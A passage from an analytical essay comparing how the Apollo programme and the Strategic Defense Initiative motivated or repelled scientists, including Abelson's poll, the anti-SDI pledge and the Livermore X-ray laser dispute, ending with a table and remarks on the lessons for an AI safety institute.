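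A shared goal didn't guarantee careful work either. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. Investigators found many faults in the spacecraft's design, manufacture and quality control. Gene Kranz, a flight director, later recalled telling his staff that they had cared too much about the schedule and ignored problems they saw every day. NASA spent more than a year and a half redesigning the spacecraft before flying a crew in it, and still met Kennedy's deadline. Either the schedule had been less tight than people thought, or the agency had become better at working to it.

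### Scientists who wanted different priorities

Many scientists thought the space race was making NASA study the wrong things. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, argued in 1963 that robots could do most of the worthwhile research on the moon for much less money. He told a Senate committee that Apollo was taking talented people away from other subjects, including medicine. He also reported an informal poll in which 110 scientists opposed the current plan for a crewed landing and 3 supported it.

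Abelson did not poll a random sample, and he deliberately left out scientists with connections to NASA because he reasoned that they had a stake in the programme. This removed people with a financial reason to support Apollo, but also many who had joined because they believed in it. If scientists as a whole had been evenly divided, an opponent would have had to be about 37 times as likely as a supporter to appear in the poll. An informal poll is unlikely to be that biased by accident, but such a large bias is less implausible when the pollster has excluded the programme's own scientists. The poll is fair evidence that many outsiders disliked Apollo, but it doesn't show that 97 percent of scientists did.

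Abelson's complaint is a version of the argument about neglected problems. Science may gain if a mission attracts a physicist from a crowded field, but if it attracts someone who would have cured a disease, the cure is lost, and that loss is easy to miss when the mission succeeds. Nobody knows how many such people Apollo attracted. Apollo also paid for research and training at universities, so the number of scientists wasn't fixed.

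### After the landing

After NASA won the race to the moon in July 1969, it flew six more Apollo missions there, five of which landed, and the work became more scientific. This suggests that the race was not the only reason for the programme. On the first landing, Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin spent about two and a half hours outside their spacecraft and collected 22 kilograms of rock and soil. The last crew, in December 1972, spent 22 hours outside, drove a rover and collected 110 kilograms. It included Harrison Schmitt, a geologist and the only professional scientist to walk on the moon.

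This change came too late for some researchers. Eugene Shoemaker, who had led the geology team for the first landings, announced in October 1969 that he was leaving, and complained that NASA treated science as an afterthought. NASA had already begun planning longer stays with better equipment, but it could put more effort into them once it had proved that a landing was possible.

Apollo also shrank. In 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings because Congress and President Richard Nixon wanted to spend the money on other things. The number of people working for NASA and its contractors had already fallen from about 400,000 in the mid-1960s to roughly half that by the first landing. Most of those who left had been designing and building equipment, and their employers no longer needed them once it was ready. The job losses are therefore weak evidence of how long people stay motivated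 after reaching a goal.

### An appeal to those who made the bomb

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked the American scientific community, which had created nuclear weapons, to work for peace instead by finding a way to make those weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, would study how to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with lasers, particle beams and interceptors, many of them based in space.

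Reagan's appeal for SDI was closer to a mission frame than the Manhattan Project's had been. A physicist who hated nuclear weapons could in principle work on SDI for that reason. Many physicists rejected this view of the work because they thought the Soviet Union could overwhelm any shield by building more missiles and decoys, so the attempt would speed up the arms race. They shared Reagan's goal of reducing the danger from nuclear weapons but did not think his programme would achieve it.

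Some of the people who did join seem to have come mainly for the physics. The journalist William Broad spent time with young researchers at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California for his 1985 book *Star Warriors*. Peter Hagelstein, whose ideas helped make possible a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, had hoped to build an X-ray laser for biology and medicine. He left Livermore for a university in 1986.

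Livermore is also a warning about how a stirring purpose affects the reporting of results. Teller, by then the best-known advocate of missile defence, wrote to senior officials that the X-ray laser was making remarkable progress. Roy Woodruff, who managed the laboratory's weapons research, thought these letters were badly misleading and tried to send corrections. The laboratory's director stopped him, and in 1985 Woodruff resigned from his post. Physicists also found that a flaw in the measuring equipment could make the laser look brighter than it was. Teller probably believed sincerely in the goal, but the laboratory also had a financial reason to tolerate his optimism.

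### The pledge to refuse money

In 1985 physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986 the organisers counted about 6,500 signatures. Some 3,700 came from professors and other senior researchers, and the rest came mostly from graduate students and junior scientists. The signatories included more than half of the professors in the country's twenty leading physics departments.

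Those numbers are large, but signing was easy for someone who would never have applied for the money. A theorist who studied black holes, for example, could promise to refuse laser money without changing her plans. To know how much research the pledge withheld, one would need to know how many signatories had been working on relevant subjects and whether they turned down grants they could have had. A 1986 survey for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, is a better measure of general opinion because it sampled members of the main American physics society instead of inviting volunteers to sign. Just over half thought the programme was a step in the wrong direction, and fewer than a third thought it was a step in the right direction.

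SDI could do without the scientists who refused to take part. Its office for university research received thousands of proposals, and universities got only a small part of SDI's budget. Most of the money went to defence companies and government laboratories, whose employees had already chosen to work on weapons. If a programme has 3,000 applicants for 300 university grants and half of them withdraw, it still has five applicants for every grant. The withdrawals may lower the quality of the research, but the programme can still spend the money. Rabi and Bacher had much more influence in 1943 because Los Alamos didn't yet exist and few people could have replaced them.

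In 1985, the software engineer David Parnas joined an SDI panel on computing that paid $1,000 a day. He resigned within weeks and argued in a series of short papers that nobody could trust the software, since it would have to work the first time in a war that nobody could rehearse. Some colleagues privately agreed but said that the government would spend the money regardless, so they might as well use it for good research. They treated SDI as a source of funding for work they already wanted to do.

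The pledge may have had a larger effect in Washington. Officials had hoped that famous universities would make the programme look credible, and the signatures made that harder. For 1987 Congress gave SDI only about two-thirds of what Reagan had asked for, though this was still more than the year before. Congress was also trying to reduce the federal deficit, so the pledge can't fully explain the shortfall.

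An American Physical Society panel raised a more technical objection in April 1987. It concluded that researchers would need at least a decade just to find out whether lasers and particle beams could defend against missiles. Some of its members worked at weapons laboratories and had access to secret results, so people who refused all contact with SDI could not have written the report.

The Strategic Defense Initiative's purpose changed repeatedly. The original goal was to make nuclear weapons obsolete, but within a few years officials were talking about protecting missile bases and making a Soviet attack less certain to succeed. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, President George H. W. Bush redirected the work towards small or accidental attacks. Two years later the Clinton administration renamed the organisation and concentrated on defending troops from shorter-range missiles.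 Individual projects ended, but missile defence still had contractors, laboratories and supporters in Congress. The organisation outlasted its first purpose, as did Los Alamos, which went on designing nuclear weapons after Germany and Japan had surrendered.

### How far the comparison goes

An AI safety institute can't recreate the conditions that motivated scientists on the Manhattan Project. Agnew had school friends who had died in the war, and many of his colleagues had relatives in occupied Europe. A young man who refused to work on weapons might have had to fight instead. Steven Shapin noted in the Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at father of atomic bomb* (2023) that the scientists also had enormous resources and were under enormous time pressure. Apollo and SDI each cost tens of billions of dollars, so the effect of a speech is hard to separate from the effect of the jobs that followed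 it.

People also remember these programmes because they were large, and two of them because they succeeded. From 1946 to 1961 the American government spent about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft. Its supporters also presented this as a race, and in 1958 a trade magazine wrongly reported that the Soviets were already flying one. Kennedy cancelled the project before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power. Few people ask what motivated its engineers, though they may have been just as devoted as Apollo's. A study of whether a race or a mission improves research would have to include projects like this one.

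| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Strategic Defense Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| How leaders presented it | A race against a German bomb | A race to the moon, and a way to advance science | A mission to make nuclear weapons obsolete |
| Who joined | Refugees, a former pacifist, colleagues' students and enlisted men | Engineers from aviation and rocketry, and many contractors | Mostly weapons laboratories and defence companies, with some universities |
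| Who refused or objected | Meitner refused, Rabi chose radar, and physicists rejected military rank | Scientists who preferred robots or other research | About 6,500 signatories of the pledge, and Parnas |
| What people studied | Whatever would produce a working bomb soonest, with some exceptions | Landing safely first, then more geology | Lasers, particle beams, interceptors and software |
| What weakened the purpose | Germany gave up, then surrendered | America won the race | A full shield looked unachievable, and then the Soviet Union collapsed |
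| What happened next | Almost everyone stayed until Japan surrendered, then many left | Science expanded, but NASA cancelled the last three landings | Officials gave missile defence new and narrower purposes |
| Clearest sign that purpose mattered | Pacifists joined, and Feynman's staff worked faster once they knew the reason | Ordinary employees connected their tasks with the landing | Thousands of scientists promised to refuse money |
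| Clearest sign that other things mattered more | Work sped up after the German threat had gone | Staff numbers followed the building schedule | The programme easily replaced the people who refused |
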